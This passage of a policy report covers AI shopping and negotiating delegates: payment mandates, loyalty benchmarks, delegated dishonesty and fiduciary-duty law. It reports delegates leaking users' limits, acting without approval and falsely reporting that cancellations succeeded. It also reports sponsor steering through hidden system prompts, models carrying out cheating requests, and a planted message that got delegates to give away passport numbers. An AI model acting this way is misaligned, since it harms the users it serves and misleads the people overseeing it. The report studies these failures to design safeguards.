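The records can show that someone approved the terms, that the order met them, and that nobody altered the order along the way, but not that the purchase was a good one. If another shop sold the same sneakers for $160, every check would still pass. If Nadia's mandate allowed either the Feather or the Marathon, a delegate that chose the Feather to benefit its sponsor would also pass.

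None of the limits defined in AP2 ranks the acceptable options. Its documentation claims only that the limits bound the worst outcome if the model fails to make the "optimal choice". Developers can add new kinds of limit and could require the cheapest suitable offer. But the shop would then have to compare its price with its competitors' prices, which it may not know and has little reason to look up.

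The delegate also writes the mandate that the user signs. A delegate that favours a sponsor could name only the sponsor's shop in the mandate, and the separate screen would display the mandate accurately without showing the shops the delegate left out.

The signature also isn't always the user's own. In one arrangement, an outside issuer, such as a bank, vouches that the screen obtained her consent. In the other, used in the sample purchase, the deployer vouches for her consent and signs with its own key. The record then proves only that the deployer attested to her consent, which is weaker evidence if her dispute is with the deployer.

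### Do delegates keep to their mandates?

A wallet can block a payment, but a delegate can also harm its user by what it says. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills and second-hand sales. The benchmark translates five duties that US law imposes on human agents into events that a program can find in a log.

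In each negotiation, the user sets two figures. For example, she might let the delegate accept any refund of $80 or more, require it to ask her about offers between $60 and $80, and forbid it to accept anything lower. The counterparty follows a fixed script. If the delegate reveals her limit, the counterparty offers exactly that amount and won't improve on it. The table gives the results for 17 models.

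| Duty | What counts as a failure | How often it happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Agreeing to terms worse than the user's limit | 1–26% of negotiations, depending on the model |
| Authority | Accepting an offer or sharing a protected document without the approval it needs | 2–23% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing the user's limit | 2–80% |
| Confidentiality | Revealing a sensitive fact, such as a diagnosis | 3–33% |
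| Candour | Asking the user to approve an amount that nobody has offered | 0–27% |
| Diligence | Not taking the matter higher when a company stonewalls | 44% of such cases, all models together |

A negotiation counted as a success if the delegate reached the right outcome without a breach of loyalty, authority or confidentiality. The success rate ranged from 6 to 75 per cent. A simple fixed-rule program succeeded in 92 per cent of negotiations, although Liu wrote it with some knowledge of how the scenarios worked.

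Reaching a deal was poor evidence that a delegate had represented its user well, because 48 per cent of the deals involved at least one breach. Almost every model revealed the user's limit more often than it broke that limit. In one case, an internet provider had offered a $140 credit. The delegate replied that its client would file a complaint unless she got at least $145, and she got exactly that amount.

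Delegates also handled changes to a limit badly. In some negotiations the user tightened her limit partway through, and 15 per cent of the deals made after that broke the new limit. Most of the deals that broke it would have met the old one.

Liu tested several remedies on one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. A written checklist of duties made no detectable difference. Code that blocked binding steps unless they had been approved removed nearly all the unauthorised deals, but it didn't prevent disclosures because it didn't check the content of messages. This suggests that code should enforce limits on actions wherever it can, and that the safest way to protect a secret is not to give it to the assistant.

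All 17 models, including Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, were open-weight, had at most 120 billion parameters, and ran with little or no reasoning. None was a frontier model like those behind Dots, so today's leading assistants probably fail less often. The scripted counterparty was also better at exploiting a known limit than current AI negotiators are.

### Asking at the right moment

A delegate that asked about everything would rarely misunderstand its user, but it would save her little time. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) therefore measured how often delegates asked necessary and unnecessary questions while booking and buying things on simulated sites. A question was necessary if the user had left a preference open, if she wanted to be consulted before the delegate shared a particular detail, or if the price was above the amount she had authorised.

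To succeed, a delegate had to make the right purchase, stay within its authority, protect its user's data and report truthfully. One rule-following program succeeded in every task by asking exactly the necessary questions. Another did so by asking about every step, which added 2.12 unnecessary questions per task. The 17 language models' success rates ranged from 2 to 82 per cent.

The models that asked the most questions weren't the safest. Gemma-4-31B, the best model, asked 82 per cent of the necessary questions and almost no unnecessary ones. Qwen3.5-2B asked 2.84 unnecessary questions per task but only 23 per cent of the necessary ones. This pattern is partly due to the smallest models getting stuck and repeating a question, but it persists without them.

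The most common breach, which happened in 22 per cent of ordinary tasks, was sharing a detail without asking when the user had wanted to be consulted. The service nearly always needed the detail, so the user would probably have agreed, but the assistant didn't let her decide. Even when the user's notes included an instruction to check a preference before booking, the models did so only 46 per cent of the time.

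General instructions helped little. With the two models Liu tested, telling the delegate to ask when unsure brought no significant improvement, and telling it not to bother the user lowered success by about 4 percentage points. It would probably be more reliable to have software withhold the protected detail until the user answers.

A precise instruction worked much better. In another test, users asked delegates to cancel subscriptions, and the companies offered discounts or a pause instead. Without further guidance, delegates accepted an offer in 168 of 1,343 cases, nearly all involving three of the models. When the user had ruled out offers in advance, no delegate accepted one.

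A stated decision rule may also protect against steering. These users wanted the cheapest option that met their requirements, and sponsored placement hardly affected the delegates' choices, although it did great harm in CAVEAT. The difference may instead be due to the shops here, which listed only six options and showed every price.

### When approval is worth the interruption

Most people apparently want to approve purchases an agent makes for them. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* reports that only one consumer in ten would let an agent complete a purchase by itself, though Mastercard has an interest in selling ways to make people more confident in agents.

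Approval protects people only if they read what they approve, and there is little direct evidence on how often they do. Meta's executives said that people start approving by reflex, but they hadn't measured this. The people who seldom edited the AI's paragraphs in Röttger and colleagues' study may have read them and been satisfied. Liu's simulated users always answered correctly and never got tired, so their behaviour doesn't show how carefully real people would check.

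Even so, we can estimate where a threshold should lie. Asking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the action is wrong, *L* is the loss if it is, *d* is the chance that the user spots the mistake when asked, and *c* is the cost of interrupting her. Suppose an interruption takes a minute, which she values at 50 cents, and she spots half of all mistakes. If 2 per cent of the delegate's purchases are wrong, it should ask when the possible loss is above $0.50 ÷ (0.02 × 0.5), or $50.

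| Purchase | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Expected saving from asking | Ask? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toothpaste | 2% | $4 | $0.04 | No |
| Refundable $300 hotel room | 2% | $10 in trouble | $0.10 | No |
| Non-refundable flight | 2% | $400 | $4.00 | Yes |
| Non-returnable shirt, size unknown | 30% | $30 | $4.50 | Yes |

With only a price limit, the delegate would interrupt her about the hotel when it shouldn't and guess the shirt size when it should ask. The threshold for asking her should therefore also depend on how unsure the delegate is and whether she can undo the purchase.

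Now suppose the delegate makes 40 purchases a month, each with a 2 per cent chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost $400 on four of them and $5 on each of the others. Asking only about the four saves her an expected $16 and takes $2 worth of her time. Asking about all 40 saves $17.80 and takes $20 worth of her time if she reads every request. If she skims, she might spend only 10 cents' worth of time on each request but catch only a tenth of the mistakes, so the requests would save $3.56 and take $4 worth of her time.

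These numbers are invented. A real delegate would have to estimate *p* itself, and an overconfident one would ask too rarely. Some losses, such as a friend's trust or a leaked passport number, are also hard to quantify. It therefore seems sensible to require approval, whatever the estimate, for irreversible payments to new recipients, sensitive personal messages, the release of identity documents and changes to the mandate itself.

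Disloyalty needs a different remedy, because *d* may be close to zero. An approval screen that correctly shows a Feather for $950 gives Nadia no reason to object. She would have a better chance of catching the disloyalty if the screen also showed the best option the delegate rejected, with the Marathon's longer battery life beside the Feather's. This works only if the delegate found the Marathon and included it.

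Approval can also stop good decisions, though the evidence for this from Zhu and colleagues' bargaining experiment is weak.

### Reports, records and undoing mistakes

A small failure can last longer if the assistant falsely reports success. In Liu's cancellation tests, delegates failed to cancel in 440 of the cases where the company put obstacles in the way. In 184 of those, they told the user they had succeeded, so she would have kept paying for something she thought she had cancelled. The smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, produced 108 of the false reports.

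The user can't tell such a report from a true one by reading it. Building reports from records that the model can't change would be safer. For example, software could prevent an assistant from reporting a purchase until the shop's signed receipt arrives. AP2 already requires developers to protect these receipts from tampering by the model. For a cancellation, the software could check the account's status.

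A log can help reveal disloyalty if it includes the options the delegate saw and rejected. One user would learn little from a single entry, but an auditor with thousands could see whether the delegate chose the deployer's sponsors too often. AP2's receipts record only the order that went through, and the protocol doesn't specify how long anyone must keep them or how a user can retrieve them.

Whether a user can undo an assistant's action depends on the action. The user can return the sneakers within 30 days, but by the time they regret a message, the recipient has already read it.

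Revocation only stops future actions. AP2 recommends that open mandates last no longer than the task requires, and that assistants let users manage the ones still active. Ideally, the user should also be able to revoke a mandate through her wallet, since she may no longer trust the assistant. AP2's current rules don't cover revocation through the wallet.

### Who pays when the delegate errs

A user may have to bear the loss from a mistaken purchase if nobody can reverse it. US rules let people challenge unauthorised card charges and certain billing errors. But if a user authorised an assistant to buy things and it misunderstood her, she may have to pay, according to the banks cited in KSL's October 2026 report *Your AI can shop for you*.

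The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a US consumer's liability for unauthorised transactions. But according to the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for US banks, that protection may not apply if she gave her card or payment details to someone who then made payments she didn't intend, and the same could be true of AI agents. The association presents both points only as possibilities, and banks have an interest in this reading because they might otherwise bear the loss. The association also sees possible gaps in existing law but doesn't call for immediate new regulation.

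A signed mandate can help either side in a dispute. If the delegate paid $240 under a $200 limit, the user has strong evidence that she never authorised the payment. But if it bought the wrong sneakers within the limits, the shop and the bank have strong evidence that she authorised the purchase. In that case she could be worse off than if she had made an informal request, especially if the delegate wrote broader terms than she intended.

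AP2 supplies evidence for disputes but doesn't decide them. GLEIF (2026), a foundation that oversees identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can assign liability and that the missing part is a practical way to prove what authority an agent had. Such proof would help when a delegate exceeds its mandate, but it would help a user less when the delegate followed the mandate and chose badly, because nobody disputes its authority.

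### When the user gives only a goal

The controls described so far protect the user, but an assistant can understand her perfectly, work competently and serve her loyally while still cheating someone else. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them.

Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, which they instructed by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turning a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

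| How people reported | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- |
| Reported the rolls themselves | about 95% |
| Gave the program exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose examples | about 50% |
| Set only a goal | about 15% |

The pattern was nearly the same in a second study, where people could choose whether to delegate. Köbis and colleagues explain it by the moral discomfort of cheating. People who write a rule to report every 1 as a 6 can't avoid knowing that they are lying. Turning a dial towards profit is more comfortable because they can leave the method to the machine. The 15 per cent figure rests on a somewhat strict measure, since only the most accurate of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, but the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead.

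Ordinary written instructions, which are closer to how people use assistants, led to less cheating than the dial. About a quarter of these instructions asked for some dishonesty, by their writers' own account. People asked machines to cheat about as often as they asked humans, but the machines complied more often. In the die game and a similar game about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, although they were paid to comply. The language models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game.

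A general reminder about honesty did little to stop most of the models from misreporting the rolls. An explicit ban on doing so, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. Such bans are hard to apply widely because someone would have to foresee every kind of lie. The models tested (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) are now old, and current ones may refuse more often.

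The results imply that if a man tells his delegate to get as much as possible for his car, it shouldn't decide for itself whether to mention the accident. It could tell him what it plans to say about the car's history and ask him to confirm that this is true. He could still lie, but he would have to do so explicitly. Köbis and colleagues similarly advise against interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know what the machine would do.

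### Telling the other side

Someone dealing with an assistant may want to know that it is an AI, because they might then confide less, ask for written confirmation, or wait to speak to the user. But disclosure can hurt the user. In an experiment with economic games, *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that payoffs didn't fall when players could secretly hand their decisions to a language model, but players did worse when the other player knew about it. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), apparently an earlier version of the study, reports that people delegated 42 per cent of decisions when they could hide it and 38 per cent when they couldn't.

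A dishonest counterparty that knows it is dealing with an AI delegate can also use that knowledge to attack. In one of Liu's negotiations, a message disguised as an automated check said that AI agents had to confirm the customer's passport number and home address, and the delegate supplied both. Depending on the model, delegates obeyed such planted instructions 5 to 57 per cent of the time. Some platforms might also refuse to deal with a delegate that identified itself as an AI, as Resy has threatened to do.

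Each user therefore has a reason not to disclose that they are using a delegate, even if everyone would prefer other people's delegates to identify themselves, so voluntary disclosure probably won't become universal. The case for requiring disclosure seems strongest in personal conversations, where someone may reveal a secret because the delegate shared one that the user never chose to share. A hotel taking a booking has less at stake and mainly needs to know that the guest will pay.

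### Proving that a real person sent it

A credential can give the hotel that assurance without revealing much about the guest. In AP2, a shop can check that a trusted issuer or deployer has signed the delegate's mandate and that the mandate covers the purchase. The delegate shows only the terms relevant to the purchase. The shop's own software checks the limits, so the shop doesn't have to trust the model.

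Credentials could also help with problems outside payments. A restaurant could accept bookings from delegates but limit each verified person to one, so that nobody could use many delegates to reserve every table. A dating service could require proof that each profile belongs to a real person who agreed to it, which might have kept the fake profile off MoltMatch.

The proof has to cover the particular action as well as the person's identity. Luo, the student whose agent made him a dating profile, had never asked for one. A credential proving only that he was a real person and that the agent was connected to him would have made the profile look more trustworthy. To protect him, the dating service would have had to ask for a mandate to create the profile, and his agent would have had to ask him for one.

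## Should the company behind an assistant owe its user loyalty?

A delegate whose actions are limited can still favour a sponsor among the purchases its user has authorised. Human representatives have always had similar opportunities, so the law requires them to put their clients first. Some researchers want the companies behind AI assistants to owe their users the same duty.

### What a human representative owes

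Agency law governs people who act for others, such as brokers and lawyers. Under the US definition, the relationship begins when one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under that person's control. The table shows what the representative then owes the client.

| Duty | What it requires | A breach while booking the Lisbon trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loyalty | Act for the client's benefit and take no secret profit | Choosing a hotel for its commission |
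| Obedience | Follow lawful instructions and stay within the authority given | Spending $1,400 when the limit is $1,200 |
| Care | Act competently and diligently | Failing to check that the flights connect |
| Candour | Tell the client facts that matter to the decision | Not mentioning the building site next door |
| Confidentiality | Use the client's information only for the client | Telling the hotel her limit |

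Clients can't spell everything out, so the law also gives representatives the authority they can reasonably infer. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a representative who must send a document overnight for at most $100. If a $75 service has been unreliable lately, he may reasonably pay $95 for another. If he spends $150, he may have to cover the extra $50 himself.

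Loyalty applies even when the client gets exactly what she asked for. Suppose she sends someone to buy 100 widgets for $10,000, and he finds them for $9,000. He can't bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she was willing to pay that much. She doesn't have to forbid this in advance, or anticipate every other way he might profit from her errand.

### A shopping agent with secret instructions

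Riedl and Desai describe an AI agent that does something similar. A user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The user gets the right item within her limit and never learns that she could have saved $25.

A deployer could arrange this with a system prompt, instructions that the model receives along with the user's request and that the user normally doesn't see. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's rules for its models, which Riedl and Desai examined, ranks platform and developer instructions above the user's. That ranking is reasonable for a shop's own assistant, which customers can expect to promote the shop's products. It becomes a problem when a company offers the assistant as one that shops on the user's behalf.

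AI companies commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Riedl and Desai argue that these aims don't rule out the $450 purchase, since the agent completed the task and did no obvious harm. They would add loyalty to the training. They also consider a model that picks the more expensive seller because that seller opposes animal cruelty, as the model learned to do in training. Nobody profits from this choice, but the user pays more to support a cause she didn't choose.

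Training alone seems a weak remedy when the deployer wrote the secret instruction, because the deployer could override the training or rent a different model. A legal duty would have to fall on someone who can change the instruction.

### Why the software itself owes nothing

A program can't agree to represent someone in the legal sense, and it has no money to pay damages. In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, treated an AI shopping assistant as a tool and not a person under the anti-hacking law at issue. Kolt (2026) argues that the usual ways to keep representatives honest (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may fail with AI agents, because the agents work at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret.

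The company behind the assistant can pay damages, but existing agency law probably doesn't apply to it either. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) explain in the Stanford HAI brief *Designing Loyalty* that the client in an agency relationship must directly control what the representative does. A user doesn't control Meta or OpenAI in that way. The brief therefore treats agency law as a template for a new duty, which legislators or regulators would have to create.

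Without a duty of loyalty, people could lose protection when they switch from a human adviser to an AI one. The law firm ZwillGen warns that product liability, which deals with safety and defects, might replace professional duties. An assistant that books a hotel for the commission isn't defective in the ordinary sense, since it works as its deployer intended.

### The argument for a duty

The argument has four premises:

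1. Users rely on an assistant to choose or act for them.
2. They can't check its choices without redoing much of the work.
3. They give it information that someone could use against them.
4. The company behind it can gain from choices that are worse for them.

When all four are true, the company can profit at the user's expense with little risk that she will notice. The law already responds to similar situations by imposing a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to act in another person's interests. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) compares the user to a patient who can't easily tell whether she needs an operation. If doctors owed her no such duty, an unscrupulous one could sell her a useless operation.

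The law generally deals with dishonest car mechanics through contract, fraud and consumer rules, even though their customers rely on them, can't judge their work, and lose money on invented repairs. Someone could object that AI assistants need no stricter duty. Much of the answer lies in the third premise. A mechanic sees one car, while a delegate may have the user's mailbox, bank card and price limit, and can make agreements in her name. By the same reasoning, the case for a duty is much weaker for a chatbot that answers one question and keeps no record of it.

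The fourth premise is true of companies' incentives, but there is less evidence about what companies do. Experiments show that models often favour a sponsor when instructed to, and that hidden persuasion can work on real shoppers, but not that the leading companies give such instructions. A duty of loyalty could still help prevent this behaviour, particularly because users would struggle to detect a breach.

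### Two versions of the duty

Genasci Smith and colleagues would impose four obligations on developers and deployers:

- They would disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees.
- They would not let it steer users towards their own products or partners in ways that materially undermine users' interests.
- They would use the data it collects only to carry out the user's instructions, unless she gives informed consent to something else.
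- They would get her consent before certain high-stakes actions, such as some financial ones.

A lawyer who trades shares on a client's confidential information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. The data rule would also bar the deployer of a shopping agent from studying its users' purchases to learn about competitors without the users' consent, even if this didn't harm the users.

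The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority that a user has delegated, and only within the delegated task. It is modeled on a 1974 US law on employee benefits, which makes companies fiduciaries only to the extent that they perform certain functions. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where similar duties already exist. Starting there makes the proposal easier to adopt, but it would initially leave out ordinary shopping, including two of the brief's examples, Amazon's shopping agent and a travel agent that books an expensive partner hotel.

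Erickson bases the duty on how companies design assistants. If a company makes a chatbot that seems attentive and understanding and presents itself as an adviser, the company takes on some of an adviser's responsibilities. It would have to disclose or remove conflicts of interest, or have the chatbot decline to answer. A chatbot whose owner takes money from payday lenders would have to mention this when someone asks about small-business loans. The company also couldn't try to keep people talking at the expense of their mental health.

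The two versions of the duty cover different assistants. A chatbot that recommends a laptop but leaves Nadia to buy it would probably fall under Erickson's duty but not the brief's. This gap is large because people who shop with AI still mostly use it for advice. A delegate that fills in forms and has no personality would probably fall under the brief's duty but not Erickson's.

The proposals also don't settle how much loyalty requires. Consumer Reports' *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents* describes a discussion in which participants asked whether an agent must actively advance its user's interests or only avoid harming them. The answer matters for the e-book experiment, where the sponsored books were presumably about as good as the rest. Secretly promoting one would break the brief's disclosure rule, but perhaps not its rule against steering, since the reader's interests may not have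 suffered materially. Traditional agency law is stricter because it forbids an agent from profiting secretly, even if the profit does no harm.

### Tools, courts and best interests

Erickson gives two answers to the objection that an assistant is only a tool and can no more be expected to be loyal than a hammer can. An assistant, unlike a hammer, advises its user on money, health and relationships, and the duty would in any case fall on companies. The second answer seems sufficient, because a deployer may earn a commission when its assistant picks one hotel over another, while a hammer's manufacturer earns nothing from its owner's choice of nail.

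Others doubt that a duty of loyalty is workable. Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices could make the same complaint, yet they manage to meet their duties, and that AI companies have plenty of money. This answer is incomplete because a lawyer has a limited number of clients, while an assistant may make millions of choices a day that no one reviews.

But loyalty is mainly a ban on self-dealing, and it allows honest mistakes. A court could ask whether a payment influenced the assistant's choice without having to decide which of four hundred hotels was best for the traveller. The company's contracts, system prompts and training instructions could provide evidence, as could tests of loyalty such as the one *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) proposes. The hardest cases would be those where the company had given no instruction, for example if a model learned to flatter users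 because they rated flattery highly.

A duty to serve someone's best interests could also make assistants paternalistic. Erickson considers a user who asks for advice on buying a vape. An assistant that considered only the user's health might refuse. Erickson thinks it should act as an adviser and not a moral authority, so it could warn the user and still answer, but would refuse seriously harmful requests. Whether it should refuse would depend on how severe and likely the harm is, and whether it affects other people.

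That still gives the company a lot of discretion, and an assistant that considered its user's whole well-being would need to know a great deal about her. The brief's narrower duty avoids much of this problem because it covers only the delegated task. Agency law also balances loyalty with obedience. If a man asks for the cheapest hotel and it is above a nightclub, his assistant should tell him about the noise and then book it if he still wants it.

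### Would disclosure be enough?

Requiring companies to disclose their conflicts of interest would be simpler than requiring loyalty, but Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and an alternative if they dislike what they learn. A delegate's user may never see the options it rejected and may not be watching when it acts.

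The e-book experiment supports this reply, since "Sponsored" labels did little to weaken the chatbots' persuasion. The finding also counts against Erickson's version, to the extent that this version lets a company keep a conflict of interest if the company discloses it.

Disclosure would still help people other than the user. A regulator that knew which hotels pay a deployer could check whether the deployer's assistant recommends them unusually often.

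### Serving users and shareholders

The best-known objection comes from an earlier debate about social media and search companies. The law professor Jack Balkin had proposed treating companies that hold a lot of sensitive data about people as "information fiduciaries", with duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty. In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders, and that a company that makes its money by holding users' attention and showing them advertisements can't put users first without giving up much of its income. They also worried that a vague duty would distract lawmakers from changing the companies' structure and business models.

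Balkin answered that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a legal duty to users would limit what they could do for shareholders. Genasci Smith and colleagues similarly point to healthcare and finance, where duties to patients and clients coexist with, and sometimes override, duties to shareholders.

This deals with the legal conflict but not the financial one, since a company would still be tempted to breach the duty when it expected to get away with it. In the Lisbon example, the deployer earned an extra $9 when the traveller overspent by $300. If each user who proves a breach recovers her $300, steering remains profitable as long as fewer than 3 per cent of affected users win their cases, because $9 is 3 per cent of $300. If the company only had to hand over its secret profit, it would break even if every affected user won. Both calculations ignore legal costs and damage to the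 company's reputation.

Few users would sue over a hotel booking, and most wouldn't know they had a reason to. Genasci Smith and colleagues therefore say private lawsuits wouldn't be enough. They want companies to report serious incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency. This should work better for accidents than for steering, because a company that steers on purpose has little reason to report itself. They also want agents to carry credentials that identify the user, the company in control and the limits of the agent's authority. Agents now often log in with their users' credentials, so a bank can't tell when an agent exceeds its authority, and a court may have no record of which company was responsible.

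A duty of loyalty would conflict least with the business model of a company that earns money from subscriptions. It would be a bigger change for a company that takes a commission on sales, and Khan and Pozen's objection is strongest in that case. Lawmakers could ban such commissions in some markets, and a ban would be easier to enforce than a duty to ignore them.

### Loyalty to the user and harm to others

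A loyal assistant could still harm other people. Riedl and Desai argue that an assistant should be loyal unless that would mean breaking the law. In agency law, a client can't authorise a representative to commit a crime, and a representative who commits one can be penalised for it.

Obeying the law isn't always enough to protect other people. Some bots book restaurant tables and resell the reservations. Diners then pay more, and the restaurant loses money if nobody turns up. Where this is legal, loyalty to the user gives the assistant no reason to refuse.

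Agency law also protects the people a representative deals with. They can hold him personally to a contract if he hid that he was acting for someone else, and they can sue him if he exceeded his authority and they lost money. Neither remedy works against software, so either the user or a company would have to pay, and a duty of loyalty to users doesn't determine which.

### Assistants that users control

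Lawmakers could make it easier for people to use assistants that platforms don't control, instead of asking platforms to be loyal. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) contrasts "platform agents", which serve companies that run, or hope to run, large online services, with "agent advocates", which serve only their users. Agent advocates might run on the user's own device or in an encrypted private cloud.

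Kapoor and colleagues expect platform agents to dominate by default. Platforms already have the users and their data, have spent billions on AI, and can buy or undercut smaller rivals. An assistant that has learned about someone for years is also hard to leave. The paper recommends three changes:

- **Open models.** Governments would support capable models that anyone can download, and affordable computing power to run them. A small company could then build an assistant without depending on a competitor's model.
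- **Interoperability.** Assistants from different makers would use common protocols and carry credentials. Clearing houses, similar to those for payments, would watch for fraud and collusion and offer a remedy when something goes wrong.
- **Competition rules.** Regulators would stop platforms from blocking assistants, might require them to offer a direct connection for authorised ones, and would make sure that users could take their data elsewhere.

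Having the user or someone she trusts write the assistant's instructions would remove one important source of steering, because sponsors could not insert their preferences there.

Running an open model privately wouldn't stop shops from steering the assistant through their pages. A user who switched to a model small enough to run herself might get an assistant that is easier to fool, and the model may also have biases from its training that she can't see. Most people would presumably still get their assistant from a company, even if it ran on an open model.

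Kapoor and colleagues accept much of this. They acknowledge that companies building agent advocates would face the same profit incentives and might later turn the advocates into platform agents. They also acknowledge that earlier attempts to decentralise the internet often failed, and that people may prefer the convenience of a platform's assistant. But they argue that assistants can weaken platforms' hold on users in ways earlier technology couldn't, for example by combining several social media feeds or connecting people who use different messaging services.

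User control and a duty of loyalty could work together. The duty would protect people who stay with a big company's assistant, and their being able to leave would give the company a reason to treat them well. Kapoor and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent's credentials could certify that it has a fiduciary responsibility to its user.

### May a shop turn an assistant away?

A user-controlled assistant is of little use if shops can refuse it. The main court case so far concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet has an assistant that can shop on Amazon. When a user asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for using the site.

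In an October 2025 letter, Amazon (2025) complained that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies reached terms, then sent them back in without notice. Perplexity had also chosen not to have Comet identify its assistant to websites; identification would have let Amazon block the assistant. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court issued a preliminary injunction against Perplexity.

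On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the injunction. The law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer without permission, and the judges concluded that the user is the one accessing Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's servers communicate with the user's computer, not with Amazon's. The court added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* notes that the institute and two civil liberties groups had urged the court to reject that reading.

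Amazon also argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, which would spoil customers' experience of the store. The court considered this weak evidence of harm. Agents do often choose badly in tests, partly because shops' pages steer them.

The ruling doesn't give users a right to send an assistant wherever they like. The court limited its decision to the facts of the case and said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition as claims that platforms can still bring. It gives the example of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. hiQ won an appeal under the anti-hacking law, but a court later found that it had broken LinkedIn's terms, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban.

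The assistant's design matters too. Ropes & Gray advise that an assistant contacting a shop directly from its company's servers might get a different result. That could affect any delegate that keeps working after its user closes her laptop.

Amazon then asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court turned down Amazon's latest request on 10 September, which left the August ruling in place. The case continues in the district court. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint later that month and accused Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. The result could change if Amazon can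 show that Comet works differently from how the judges understood it.

Amazon also blocked Meta's Muse from its store, so a shop can still keep an assistant out by technical means. Yet Amazon's own agent, a feature called "Buy for Me" introduced in 2025, buys products from competitors' sites while the customer stays in the Amazon app, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

A similar dispute in China ended faster. In December 2025 ByteDance released a phone assistant, Doubao, that could operate other apps by reading the screen and tapping. Some people who used it with WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payments app, were logged out. Tencent suggested that existing security measures might have caused this. ByteDance switched off the WeChat function within days, without a court ruling. In August 2026 Genasci Smith and colleagues described Doubao as able to work across any app with the user's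 permission, but the WeChat episode suggests that it may also need permission from the app's owner.

The argument for users is that they can already do all of these things by hand, and an assistant changes only how. Platforms reply that automated visitors add load, make fraud harder to spot, skip advertising and may expose other people's data. Zhang and Xu argue that giving platforms an unlimited right to refuse assistants would discourage investment, because a platform could wait until a company had built an assistant for its site and then demand a share of the profits. An unlimited right for users would give the assistant's company too little reason to prevent harm to others.

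In their model, the best rule depends on the service. Platform control is more attractive where other people's privacy matters most, and user control where the assistant creates most of the value. By that reasoning, WeChat has a better case for control than Amazon, because chats, unlike shopping baskets, contain other people's messages. Zhang and Xu's compromise, protected access for certified assistants, would also make it easier for assistants to be honest. Perplexity had a reason to hide its assistant because Amazon would have blocked it. A certified assistant could identify itself without being refused just for being automated.

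### The law in December 2026

None of the main laws in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom imposes a general duty of loyalty on companies that offer AI assistants. Existing rules on deception, advertising and competition cover parts of the problem.

**United States.** Congress had passed no comprehensive law on AI agents by August 2026, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues. The closest proposal to a duty of loyalty is the AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner put forward as a discussion draft in June. It would bar agents from benefiting their providers in ways that harm users. Providers would register with the FTC, which would keep a list of trusted ones. The standards agency NIST would also have to develop credentials that expire and that users can revoke, but companies wouldn't have to adopt them. Genasci Smith and colleagues would make adopting them a condition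 of registration.

The FTC can already act against unfair or deceptive practices. So far it has mostly pursued companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, and it is unclear whether it would treat hidden steering as unfair. Its endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility, which should in theory cover an assistant's referral fees. State laws mostly deal with narrower matters such as deepfakes. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024, but in May 2026, before that law took effect, the state replaced it with a weaker one.

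The European Union's AI Act bans some harmful forms of manipulation and sets stricter rules for systems intended for uses it lists as high-risk. A shopping assistant that favours a partner's hotel without telling the user could fall outside both. The Digital Markets Act stops platforms designated by the European Commission, which can include virtual assistants, from favouring their own products in certain ways.

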